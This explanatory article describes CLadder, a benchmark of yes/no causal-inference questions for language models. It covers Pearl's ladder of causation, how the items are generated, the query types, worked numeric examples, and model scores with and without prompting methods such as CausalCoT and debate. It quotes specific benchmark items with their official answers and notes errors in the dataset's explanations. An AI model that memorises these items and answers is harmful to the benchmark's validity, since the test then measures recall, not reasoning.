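# CLadder: a benchmark for causal reasoning in language models

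## How CLadder turns causal models into yes/no questions (2023)

CLadder is a set of 10,112 yes/no questions that test whether language models can do formal causal inference, which means working out how one thing affects another from a stated set of causes and a few probabilities. Jin, Chen and colleagues presented it in *CLadder* (2023) at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A typical item describes an imaginary world in which a husband and a wife may each set an alarm clock. It gives the chance that the alarm rings when the husband sets it and when he does not, then asks whether his setting it lowers that chance. A program computes the correct answer from an explicit causal model.

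CLadder's first author, Zhijing Jin, now directs the Jinesis AI Lab at the University of Toronto, which dates its formal start to December 2024, a year after the paper. Two of the benchmark's eleven authors, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zurich, supervised Jin's doctorate, according to *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), an interview by the European research network ELLIS. Jin has kept working on causal reasoning since moving to Toronto, including on *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, with He, Huang and colleagues (2026).

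Jin and colleagues built CLadder because a model could pass the existing tests from memory. Those tests mostly covered commonsense causality, meaning everyday causes and effects described in ordinary language. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests mix causal knowledge with causal reasoning, since a model that has often read that smoking causes cancer can repeat it without inferring anything. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) conjectured that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting a causal fact stated in its training text. According to *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), Jin and colleagues argued that the earlier datasets had no formal rules of construction, so a right answer could not show whether a model had reasoned or recited. They therefore tied every question to a formal causal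 model and included worlds that contradict anything a model could have read.

### The ladder of causation

The theory behind CLadder comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Rung 1, association or "seeing", covers how learning X changes the odds of Y. Rung 2, intervention or "doing", covers what happens to Y if someone makes X happen. Rung 3, counterfactuals or "imagining", covers what Y would have been if X had been different, given what did happen. The hierarchy is commonly called the "Ladder of Causation", as in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026). A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the lower two kinds, but correlations alone, however many, do not settle a question about intervention.

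Inferring effects from correlations requires assumptions. A causal graph shows these assumptions as arrows from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. A structural causal model adds the rules and probabilities that determine each variable from its causes. The notation do(X=1) means setting X to 1 by intervention, rather than observing that X is 1. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) formally defines an intervention as removing the model's rule for X and fixing X at the chosen value. So P(Y=1 | X=1) is the chance that Y is 1 among cases where X is 1, while P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the chance that Y would be 1 if X were set to 1 for everyone.

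A constructed example, which is not a CLadder item, makes the difference concrete. Let X be whether a student takes an optional advanced course, Y whether the student passes the final exam, and Z whether the student arrived well prepared. Preparation affects both course-taking and passing, and the course itself affects passing. Half of all students are well prepared, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. Prepared students favour the course: P(Z=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Z=1 | X=0) = 0.2. The chances of passing are:

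| | No course (X=0) | Course (X=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly prepared (Z=0) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Well prepared (Z=1) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The course helps prepared students by 0.1 and harms unprepared ones by 0.2. Does it raise the pass rate?

On rung 1 the question is whether students who took the course pass more often than those who did not. Each group keeps its actual mix of prepared and unprepared students:

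P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66
P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38
Difference: 0.66 − 0.38 = **+0.28**

On rung 2 the question is what would happen if the school put everyone on the course, compared with no one. Now course-taking carries no information about preparation, and the mix is half and half on both sides. The result is the average treatment effect (ATE):

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45
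P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50
ATE: 0.45 − 0.50 = **−0.05**

On rung 3 one can ask whether the course helped the students who in fact took it. Their having taken it is evidence about them: it raises the chance that they were well prepared from 0.5 to 0.8. One keeps that updated figure, changes X to 0 in imagination, and recomputes. This gives the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT):

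Pass rate with the course, as observed: 0.66
Pass rate had the same students skipped it: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
ETT: 0.66 − 0.62 = **+0.04**

The three questions use the same graph and numbers, but their answers are yes, no and yes. The ATE and the ETT average the same two effects, +0.1 and −0.2, and differ only in the weights. The ETT is on the top rung because it combines the treatment people received with one they didn't. In the notation of *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), it requires a quantity of the form P(Y_x | X = x′), the distribution of Y under do(X=x) among people whose observed treatment was x′. A language model that does the arithmetic correctly can still get such a question wrong by computing the quantity from a neighbouring rung.

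### From a graph to a question

CLadder generates problems like this one automatically. According to *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a later benchmark that extends CLadder, the generator first selects a causal graph and a query type (the kind of causal question). A causal inference engine then works out the symbolic question and its true answer. Finally, the generator picks a story that fits the graph and puts the problem into words. Clarke and colleagues found that the generator samples its probabilities from lists in each story's configuration file, so in the code the story enters earlier than this outline suggests.

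CLadder uses ten graph types, most of them small textbook patterns with three or four variables. The alarm-clock story uses the "mediation" graph, in which the husband's action affects the alarm both directly and through what the wife does. Other types include a chain and a confounding graph, which the course example uses. The labels can mislead readers who know the textbook terms. A fork usually means one cause with two effects, but CLadder's "fork" has two causes of one outcome, such as a man and a candle that both affect how dark a room is.

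The variables take their names from the story, and the sampled probabilities complete the model. One completed model yields many questions; the model behind the repository's main worked example produced 60. For each question, the engine derives and evaluates an estimand, the formula that answers the causal question from the available data. In one item on the dataset page of the team's Hugging Face account, causal-nlp, an alarm clock rings 26% of the time when the husband does not set it and 76% when he does. Nothing in the causal graph affects whether he sets it, so there is no confounding to remove. The average treatment effect (ATE) is 0.76 − 0.26 = 0.50. Because the effect is positive, the answer to whether setting the alarm decreases the chance of ringing is no.

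Confounded graphs need more work. In a story about a dismissal, a chief executive influences both a manager and a director, and either of the latter can get an employee fired. To find the manager's effect, the engine compares cases with the same decision by the chief executive, then averages over those decisions. In one item the effect is 0.52 − 0.16 in the 87% of cases where the chief executive does not want the employee fired, and 0.71 − 0.37 in the other 13%:

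ATE = 0.87 × 0.36 + 0.13 × 0.34 = 0.36

Templates then produce each prompt, which consists of a background describing the graph, the numerical information, and the question. The background opens by telling the model to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned factors or causal relationships, since an unmentioned common cause could overturn almost any answer. The generator can also ask about the same quantity in opposite wordings ("increase" or "decrease", "more likely" or "less likely"), so that one computed number gives a question answered yes and another answered no. This repetition leaves patterns in the questions, which later became the main reason for doubting high scores.

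The templates sometimes produce contradictory prompts. The dismissal item describes all four groups as having chief executives who fire employees, although the first two figures are for groups whose chief executives do not. The manager's signature raises the chance of dismissal in both pairs, so the answer is still correct, but a careful reader would notice the contradiction. The file's step-by-step explanations also contain errors. For one mediation question, the stated formula gives 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32, which matches the value on file, but the arithmetic line beside it pairs the wrong numbers and comes to 0.44. Anyone who uses these explanations to train or grade a model should recompute them first.

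### The ten query types

The rungs and counts below are the dataset's own.

| Rung | Query type | Questions | What a model must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal distribution | 1,580 | Whether the outcome is more likely than not overall |
| 1 | Correlation | 1,422 | Whether the outcome is more common among cases with X=1 than with X=0 |
| 1 | Explaining away | 158 | Whether, among cases with a given value of a common effect, one cause makes the other more or less likely |
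| 2 | Average treatment effect (ATE) | 1,422 | Whether setting X to 1 for everyone, compared with 0, raises the chance of the outcome |
| 2 | Backdoor adjustment set | 1,580 | Whether to study X's effect by comparing cases overall or within levels of a third variable |
| 2 | Collider bias | 158 | Whether two causes that correlate only because of how the cases were selected affect each other |
| 3 | Effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) | 1,264 | Whether those who had X=1 would have fared differently with X=0 |
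| 3 | Natural direct effect (NDE) | 316 | Whether X affects the outcome apart from its influence through a mediator |
| 3 | Natural indirect effect (NIE) | 790 | Whether X affects the outcome through the mediator |
| 3 | Deterministic counterfactual | 1,422 | What would have happened under a different X, in a world without chance |

Explaining away and collider bias both involve a collider, a variable with two causes. The causes become correlated among cases that share the same value of the collider. Vamosi reproduces a collider-bias item in which talent and effort each help a student get into an elite institution. Among admitted students, talent and effort have a correlation of −0.66, because a less talented student who got in probably worked hard. An explaining-away question is about this correlation, which is real, so the question belongs on rung 1. The collider-bias question is whether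 talent *affects* effort among those students. It does not, so a model that mistakes the correlation for an effect gets the item wrong.

Backdoor questions contain no numbers. They describe two methods, looking at a correlation in general or case by case according to some variable, and ask whether one is more correct than the other. In the alarm story, splitting the cases by what the wife did is a mistake, because the husband's choice takes effect partly through her action. In the dismissal story, splitting by the director's action is correct, because the chief executive influences both the manager and the director. Holding the director's action fixed blocks the misleading route from manager to chief executive to director to employee. Such a route, which starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, is called a backdoor path.

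Direct and indirect effects can pull in opposite directions. In one alarm-clock model the wife sets the alarm 61% of the time if the husband has not, and only 1% of the time if he has. The alarm rings with probability 0.11 if neither sets it, 0.60 if only the wife does, 0.46 if only the husband does and 0.92 if both do. The direct effect changes the husband's action but leaves the wife behaving as she would have if he had not set the alarm:

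NDE = 0.39 × (0.46 − 0.11) + 0.61 × (0.92 − 0.60) = 0.33

The indirect effect does the reverse. The husband's own action stays at "not set", and only the wife's behaviour shifts to what it would have been had he set it:

NIE = (0.60 − 0.11) × (0.01 − 0.61) = −0.29

So the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring by setting it, but less likely to ring because his wife then relies on him. Both effects are rung 3 quantities because each combines the husband's action in one hypothetical world with the wife's response in another, and no single experiment could produce both together. The two effects do not add up exactly to the total effect of about 0.06, because whether the wife sets the alarm matters slightly less when the husband has set it.

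Deterministic counterfactual questions don't use probabilities. Suppose an alarm rings whenever either spouse sets it, and both set it. If the husband had not set it, the alarm would still have rung. Working this out takes logic more than statistics, but it still requires following the arrows in the causal graph.

Questions on a higher rung do not always require harder arithmetic. In the alarm story, nothing confounds the husband's choice, so the correlation, the ATE and the ETT all come from the same subtraction, and the questions differ only in wording. Researchers also differ in how they assign query types to rungs. Clarke and colleagues list collider bias under rung 1, and explaining away and the ETT under rung 2. Per-rung scores in a paper that follows their scheme would therefore cover a different mix of questions than scores in a paper that follows the dataset's.

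### A question the graph cannot settle alone

In the repository's main worked example, question 16825, living near a college affects whether people get a degree, a degree affects salary, and unobserved confounders affect both degree and salary. Among people who live far from a college, 40% have a degree and 35% have a high salary. Among those who live near one, the figures are 73% and 53%. The question is whether a degree decreases the chance of a high salary.

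One cannot compare graduates with non-graduates here, because the hidden factors may explain the gap. Proximity offers a way round. It is an instrumental variable: it shifts the treatment, has no connection with the hidden factors, and reaches the outcome only through the treatment. The official solution divides its effect on salary by its effect on education:

(0.53 − 0.35) / (0.73 − 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.33 = 0.55

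The result is positive, so the answer is no.

This ratio equals the ATE only under a further assumption, which the prompt does not state. The simplest version is that a degree adds the same amount, b, to everyone's chance of a high salary. Then people near a college differ from people far away in their chance of a high salary only because more of those nearby have degrees. The salary gap of 0.18 must therefore equal b times the education gap of 0.33, which makes b = 0.55. A weaker condition also suffices: people whose education depends more on distance must gain as much from a degree, on average, as other people do.

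Without such a condition, the ratio is a weighted average that favours people whose education responds to distance. If living near a college never deters anyone from getting a degree, the ratio is the average effect among people who would get a degree only if they lived near a college. Their gain could be large even if a degree did little for everyone else, or harmed them. The repository's solution goes straight from the graph to the formula. A model could reasonably object that the ATE was not determined, but its response would be scored as wrong unless it still answered no.

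### What is in the dataset

The main file contains 5,056 questions with the answer yes and 5,056 with the answer no, so random guessing gets about 50% right. Rungs 1 and 2 have 3,160 questions each, and rung 3 has 3,792. Query types are distributed far less evenly. Collider bias and explaining away each make up 1.6% of the questions, so a model could get every collider-bias question wrong and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

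To separate reasoning from recall, CLadder includes versions that relate differently to common sense. The commonsense version mixes easy questions, where the causes work roughly as one would expect, with hard ones, where the graph is the same but the strengths of the effects are counterintuitive. The anti-commonsense version replaces either the treatment or the outcome with something unrelated, so that ear shape, for example, affects tar deposits in the lungs. The nonsense version replaces all the variables with random four-letter words, so that "zory" might affect "gwet", and a model cannot use familiar facts about the variables to answer.

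Each version has about 10,000 questions, and the main file contains 10,112 questions drawn evenly from the versions. That file is labelled "balanced" in the repository and belongs to the v1 release. The team also released v1.5, and uploaded both releases to Hugging Face on 23 December 2023, according to the change log of causal-nlp's *CLadder* (2023). v1.5 has separate files for balanced, easy, hard, commonsense, anti-commonsense and non-commonsense sets. The question generator is also public, and Clarke and colleagues used it to produce 9,866 new questions. Two papers that report "accuracy on CLadder" may therefore have tested their models on different questions.

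## First results and the CausalCoT prompt (2023 and later tests)

The models tested in 2023 did poorly on CLadder. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), by Wu, Kuang and colleagues, Jin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, answered 62.03% of the questions correctly, according to the 2023 results that Vamosi reproduces, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that reliably answered about a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would get about the same score.

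Yu and Zhou report that an early LLaMA model scored only about 44%. Random guessing over thousands of questions would almost never score that far below 50%, so something else must have lowered the score, perhaps outputs that contained no usable answer.

GPT-4 scored about the same on all three rungs: 63.01% on association (rung 1), 62.82% on intervention (rung 2) and 60.55% on counterfactuals (rung 3). It was weak even on rung 1, where most questions need only the ordinary rules of probability. A model that had mastered statistics but not causality would have scored well on rung 1 and much lower on the other two.

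### The prompt, step by step

Jin and colleagues tried to raise these scores without further training by using a prompt called CausalCoT. It is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt's steps imitate those of the causal inference engine that computes CLadder's correct answers.

The course example from the previous section illustrates each step. The question is whether taking the course increases the chance of passing. The correct answer is no, but a mistake at any step can lead to the wrong answer, yes.

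1. Extract the graph: preparation → course, preparation → passing, course → passing. A model that reverses the first arrow makes preparation a result of the course. It then counts the benefit of being prepared as part of the course's effect and gets +0.28.
2. Name the query type, from a list of ten. This is an average treatment effect. A model that mistakes it for the effect on the students who took the course gets +0.04.
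3. Write the query formally: P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)). Without the do( ), this becomes a comparison between students who chose the course and students who didn't, which again gives +0.28.
4. Collect the data: the share of well-prepared students, P(Z=1) = 0.5, and the four pass rates. A model that swaps the two rates for poorly prepared students gets +0.15.
5. Derive the estimand. Here that means finding the course's effect at each level of preparation, then averaging by how common each level is among all students. A model that looks only at well-prepared students gets +0.10.
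6. Calculate: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05. A lost minus sign gives +0.15.

The model then answers yes or no, and can still contradict its own calculation. Some mistakes don't affect the answer, because it depends only on the sign of the result. A model that used the mix of students who skipped the course (20% prepared, 80% not) would get −0.14, an incorrect value with the correct sign.

The prompt leaves the hardest part, the fifth step, to the model. In Vamosi's adapted version, the wording for this step mentions counterfactual prediction, basic probability and "do-calculus", Pearl's rules for rewriting expressions that contain do( ), but it gives no formulas. It reminds a model to do something like adjusting for a confounder without explaining how.

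### Where the gain came from

With CausalCoT, GPT-4 reached 70.40%.

| Questions | GPT-4 | With CausalCoT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.03 | 70.40 | 8.37 |
| Rung 1 (association) | 63.01 | 83.35 | 20.34 |
| Rung 2 (intervention) | 62.82 | 67.47 | 4.65 |
| Rung 3 (counterfactuals) | 60.55 | 62.05 | 1.50 |
| Commonsense | 62.27 | 69.25 | 6.98 |
| Nonsense | 63.09 | 71.58 | 8.49 |
| Anti-commonsense | 60.47 | 70.12 | 9.65 |

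CausalCoT gave GPT-4 roughly 850 more correct answers across the 10,112 questions, but about 640 of them were on rung 1. On rung 3, the gain was fewer than 60 questions out of 3,792, which is small enough to be due to chance.

CausalCoT, a prompt designed for causal inference, helped most on rung 1, where the questions involve little of it. On that rung, a model that has collected the right probabilities can usually finish with standard formulas, and writing out the calculations makes mistakes less likely. On rungs 2 and 3, the model must first turn an expression about an intervention or an imagined world into one that can be calculated from the data, a step the prompt leaves to the model.

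Another possible explanation, though at most a partial one, is that the steps for collecting data and calculating help little on backdoor questions, which make up half of rung 2, or on deterministic counterfactuals, which make up more than a third of rung 3. In one backdoor answer that Vamosi prints, the model Qwen3 wrote at both steps that the question provided no numerical data. Even if the entire gain came from the remaining questions, it would amount to about 9 points on those in rung 2 and 2.4 on those in rung 3. For the gain on those questions to approach 20 points, the prompt would have to have made GPT-4 considerably worse at the questions without numbers.

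These scores also don't show whether the gain came from the causal steps or from writing out any reasoning at all. A plain instruction to think step by step might have produced much of the same gain, which is fairly plausible because the gain was concentrated on rung 1.

### Familiar and unfamiliar worlds

With CausalCoT, GPT-4 scored 69.25% on commonsense questions, 71.58% on nonsense ones and 70.12% on anti-commonsense ones, which contradict common sense. The largest difference is 2.3 points, which is close to what chance would produce with roughly 3,400 questions in each group. If GPT-4 had been reciting familiar facts, one would instead expect it to do best on the commonsense questions and worst on the anti-commonsense ones.

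This is evidence against the simplest version of the recitation theory, in which a model gets its answers by recognising the subject. Familiar words may still have had an influence, because background knowledge could help on the easy commonsense questions and mislead on the counterintuitive ones, leaving the average unchanged. The three groups also contain different questions. A stricter test would change the names within the same question, as Yu and Zhou later did.

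Clarke and colleagues quote Jin and colleagues as writing both that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality" and that some of the paper's prompts "elicit sound causal reasoning". The first, more cautious statement fits the scores better, because GPT-4 with CausalCoT still got 38% of the counterfactual questions wrong, when guessing would have got 50% wrong.

Later papers have not always reported the result accurately. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives GPT-4's score as 64% and places its failures mainly at the intervention level. Whatever the source of the 64%, the scores by rung don't support the claim about intervention. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on intervention questions than on counterfactual ones without CausalCoT, and more than five points higher with it.

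### Later tests of CausalCoT

The prompt has had mixed results on other models. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models with 1,200 new yes/no counterfactual questions. Each question describes five to nine events with invented names, explains which cause which without giving probabilities, and asks whether the last would still occur if an earlier one had not. Two doctoral students trained in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions.

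Without special instructions, most of the models scored about 50%, and several gave the same answer to nearly every question. The CausalCoT prompt raised GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, from 52.8% to 75.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, from 51.9% to 74.2%. GPT-3.5 fell from 50.6% to 49.1%. Babbage-002, a small older OpenAI model, fell to 9.8% because most of its outputs were unreadable.

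Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten models improved with CausalCoT, six of them by more than seven points. They write that most models showed minimal or no improvement, which understates these gains. The three models that got worse were all older OpenAI models, which may have been less able to follow the prompt's long list of instructions.

Their analysis of the remaining errors is more useful. They sorted the mistakes made under CausalCoT into three kinds: misreading the causal relationships or the given values, making an error in the inference, and giving a final answer that contradicted the working. Inference errors accounted for 86% of the mistakes. Models could usually extract the graph but failed to work out what followed from it. This agrees with GPT-4's results on CLadder, where the prompt helped least on the questions that required the most causal inference.

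Chen and colleagues then wrote their own prompt, CoIn, which spells out the steps of the inference. The model works out what the observed facts imply, applies the imagined change, calculates each variable once its causes are known, and checks every value against the rules. GPT-4o reached 89.4% with CoIn. The prompt also includes several worked examples, so its score isn't directly comparable with CausalCoT's, but the result suggests that models needed a procedure more than a list of headings.

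They also ran the three methods on counterfactual questions, the top rung of CLadder, using Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Accuracy was 64.20% with a standard prompt, 64.77% with CausalCoT and 78.98% with CoIn, so CausalCoT again made almost no difference. These percentages match 113, 114 and 139 correct answers out of 176. If the sample was 176 questions, CausalCoT got one more right than the standard prompt.

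The worst result for CausalCoT comes from Yu and Zhou, who tested it in 2026 on five open-weight models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, using only rung 2 questions from the commonsense group. Average accuracy was 30.9%, compared with 62.6% when the same models only had to answer yes or no. On average, 48.1% of outputs contained no readable answer. Yu and Zhou conclude that the method does not carry over to models of this size, although researchers often use it as a baseline for them.

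Taken at face value, 30.9% would mean that the prompt made these models much worse than a coin toss. The test doesn't support that reading, for three reasons:

- Yu and Zhou used a shortened prompt with four steps: identify the causal structure, decide which rung the question belongs to, identify any adjustment, and compute the answer. It had no separate steps for writing the query formally or collecting the data.
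- They cut off each output at 256 tokens, the words and word fragments that models produce. That is less than 200 words of English, which leaves little room for a calculation and a conclusion.
- They counted every unreadable output as wrong.

About 60% of the readable answers were correct (30.9 out of 51.9), roughly the same as with the direct prompt. The figure is approximate because the share of unreadable outputs seems to include versions of the questions with renamed variables. Some answers may also have been counted as readable by accident, because the scoring program took the last yes or no in the output. An unfinished sentence such as "there is no confounder" could therefore count as a no.

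Results from another prompt in the same study suggest that the length limit and the answer format were the main problem. The prompt had five steps, allowed 512 tokens and required a fixed final line. Only 3.4% of outputs were unreadable, and accuracy was 57.2%.

None of this shows that CausalCoT helped the five models. If they had guessed whenever they gave no readable answer, their average would have been about 55%, still below their average with the direct prompt. Size alone is probably not the obstacle, since CausalCoT raised Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 50.4% to 64.8% in Chen and colleagues' test.

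## Reasoning models, debate and symbolic checking (2025 to 2026)

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without a prompt like CausalCoT to set out the steps. In *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review later updated with models from early 2025, reasoning models scored far higher on CLadder than earlier models. Among the earlier models, which were told to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 72% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 76%. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 scored 89.0%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 92.2%.

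For a human baseline, Yu and colleagues trained three graduate students in causal reasoning and gave them 100 random CLadder questions. The students averaged 94.8%, with no breakdown by rung. This average does not quite match the description, since three whole-number scores out of 100 cannot average 94.8.

Yu and colleagues also used only 100 questions for most of the strongest models, to save time and money. If a model gets 92 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%. For o1 it runs from about 81% to 94%. o3-mini appears to have been tested on 500 questions, which narrows its interval to 89% to 94%. These samples are large enough to show that reasoning models beat GPT-4o, but too small to rank the reasoning models or distinguish their scores from the students'.

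The same tests help show how much of CausalCoT's benefit came from its causal steps, a question left open in 2023. GPT-4o scored 61% when it answered directly, 69% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 75% with CausalCoT. More than half of the gain came without any causal instructions, and the remaining six points are within the margin of error.

Higher scores on CLadder did not carry over to every causal test. On Corr2Cause, where models work out which causal claims follow from a list of correlations, o3-mini scored 60.6% and the students scored 94.5%. On CRAB, where models judge how strongly one news event caused another, o3-mini scored 32.2%, about the same as GPT-3.5.

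### Two models in debate

Vamosi ran reasoning models on all 10,112 questions and also tested whether two models could correct each other. The two models were Alibaba's Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both with 32 billion parameters and publicly available weights. DeepSeek made the distilled version by training an older Qwen model on the full R1's reasoning.

Each question started a separate debate of up to four rounds:

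1. A randomly chosen opener answers the question, following an adapted CausalCoT prompt, and gives its confidence. The prompt tells it to trust its reasoning even when the result contradicts common sense, because in early trials the models doubted themselves at length.
2. The other model, the critic, reads the opener's short explanation but not its full chain of reasoning, and looks for mistakes. If the critic agrees with the answer, the debate ends.
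3. If the critic disagrees, the opener reads the criticism and either changes its answer or defends it.
4. If the opener defends its answer, the critic replies once more. That reply counts as the final answer, even if the two still disagree.

| | Overall | Rung 1 | Rung 2 | Rung 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, first answer | 84.16 | 93.77 | 89.80 | 71.53 |
| Qwen3, after debate | 89.41 | 96.24 | 93.51 | 80.35 |
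| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, first answer | 78.03 | 90.67 | 77.29 | 67.94 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, after debate | 87.45 | 94.62 | 89.06 | 80.04 |

The final scores differ by almost two points, but the models failed to agree on only 148 questions, or 1.5% of the total, so the rows cannot cover the same questions. Each row probably covers the debates that the named model opened, about half of the dataset.

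Debate did better than Qwen3, the stronger model, did alone. Even when the weaker model opened, the final answers were 3.3 points more accurate than Qwen3's first answers. But debate uses more computation, and Vamosi did not test whether Qwen3 could do as well by answering each question several times and taking the most common answer. The experiment had already taken 380 hours.

Debate helped most on counterfactual (rung 3) questions, where the models disagreed most. They agreed immediately on 93% of rung 1 questions but disagreed on about a quarter of rung 3 questions. After debate, about one in five counterfactual answers was still wrong. A debate starts only when the models disagree, so it cannot correct a mistake they share.

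The models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In 577 debates, the opener gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. Consulting a critic only when the opener was unsure would have taken less computation but missed those errors.

Vamosi also gave each model 500 commonsense questions with Yu and colleagues' simpler prompt and no debate. On rung 3, Qwen3 scored 72.4% and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 67.6%, almost the same as their first answers in the main test, so CausalCoT's list of steps made little difference to these models' counterfactual reasoning. Qwen3 lost about five points on rung 1.

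The distilled DeepSeek-R1 scored 78%, well below the 92% that Yu and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1. Vamosi suggests that they either tested the full model, which has 671 billion parameters, or happened to draw easy questions. The second explanation is unlikely, because a model that gets 78% right overall would score 92 or more on fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 100 questions.

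### Scores on newly generated questions

In 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported how OpenAI models from several years performed on their 9,866 new questions from CLadder's generator. They tested some of the models both with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with reasoning set to medium where it was used.

| Query type | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
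|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 71.0 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 84.4 | 93.5 |
| Marginal distribution | 62.9 | 82.8 | 98.9 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| Correlation | 63.2 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 65.6 | 93.2 |
| Explaining away | 72.8 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| Average treatment effect | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Backdoor adjustment set | 37.8 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| Collider bias | 62.5 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
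| Effect on the treated (ETT) | 74.3 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Natural direct effect | 69.5 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
| Natural indirect effect | 63.9 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 67.1 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 72.2 | 93.4 |

OpenAI's best score without reasoning rose by about 13 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning reasoning on added 15 points to GPT-5.2's score (from 76.3% to 91.7%), 13 to GPT-5.5's and 9 to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

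Some of that gain comes from ordinary arithmetic. In one CLadder item, 81% of people like spicy food, 17% like it and have cholera, and 13% dislike it and have cholera. Dividing by the size of each group shows that cholera is more common among people who dislike spicy food (0.13 / 0.19 = 0.68) than among those who like it (0.17 / 0.81 = 0.21). Comparing 17% with 13% directly would give the opposite answer. A model has to do both divisions before it can answer, which may be why correlation questions on rung 1 were harder for GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning than most counterfactual ones.

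With reasoning on, questions about ETT and natural direct effects remained among the hardest. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 88.3% and 88.6% on ETT questions, although their scores on other types differed. The three models may have missed the same ETT questions because the official answers to those questions are wrong or disputable. Comparing their errors would test this.

Of the two newest models, GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered 94.5% of the collider bias questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 69.7%. This difference of about 107 questions accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.5's overall lead.

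GPT-4's 71.0% is nine points above the 62.03% from 2023, and Clarke and colleagues do not explain the gap. About half of it comes from the mix of questions. GPT-4 did worst on backdoor questions, which make up 16% of the original file but less than 1% of the new set. Weighting its scores on the ten question types by their original counts gives about 66.5%. This estimate is rough because the new set has only 74 backdoor questions.

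Most of the remaining gap is on rung 3. With the original weights, GPT-4's new score on rung 3 is 69.0%, up from 60.55% in 2023, while its rung 1 score is 63.5%, close to the earlier 63.01%. A different prompt or a different version of GPT-4 could explain the difference.

The mix of question types matters much less for a model that does well on almost all of them. GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on each of the easy, hard, non-commonsense and anti-commonsense sets from the original release, so unfamiliar or counterintuitive stories did not make the questions harder for it.

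### Checking the formula

A model can get a yes/no question right by luck or through flawed reasoning. DoVerifier, a program by He, Jin and colleagues, therefore ignores the yes or no and grades the formula that a model writes for a causal question. It compares this formula with CLadder's reference formula. Comparing the text alone is too strict, because formulas that look different can describe the same quantity.

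DoVerifier rewrites formulas with the three rules of do-calculus. Each rule applies only if two variables are independent in a modified causal graph, given the other variables in the expression. Every modification starts by removing the arrows into any variable that another do( ) in the expression sets. The examples below use the course story, in which preparation affects both course-taking and passing.

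- **Rule 1: add or drop an observation.** An observed variable can be dropped if it is independent of the outcome in the modified graph. Suppose that well-prepared students are also more likely to own the textbook, but owning it has no effect on passing. Once a student's preparation is known, textbook ownership adds nothing to a prediction of passing under do(course).
- **Rule 2: exchange an action for an observation.** Setting a variable can be replaced by observing it if the variable and the outcome are independent after its outgoing arrows are removed as well. Only backdoor paths could still connect them, so independence means that those paths are blocked. Among equally prepared students, seeing that someone took the course is as informative as assigning the person to it.
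- **Rule 3: add or drop an action.** An action can be dropped if its variable and the outcome are independent after the arrows into that variable are removed. (Those arrows stay if the variable is a direct or indirect cause of something observed.) Assigning a student to the course does not change how well prepared the student was beforehand.

Together with ordinary probability, rules 2 and 3 give the adjustment formula behind the course example's figure of 0.45, the pass rate if everyone took the course. Let X be taking the course, Y passing and Z being well prepared. The first line splits the pass rate by preparation:

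P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ P(Y=1 | do(X=1), Z=z) × P(Z=z | do(X=1))

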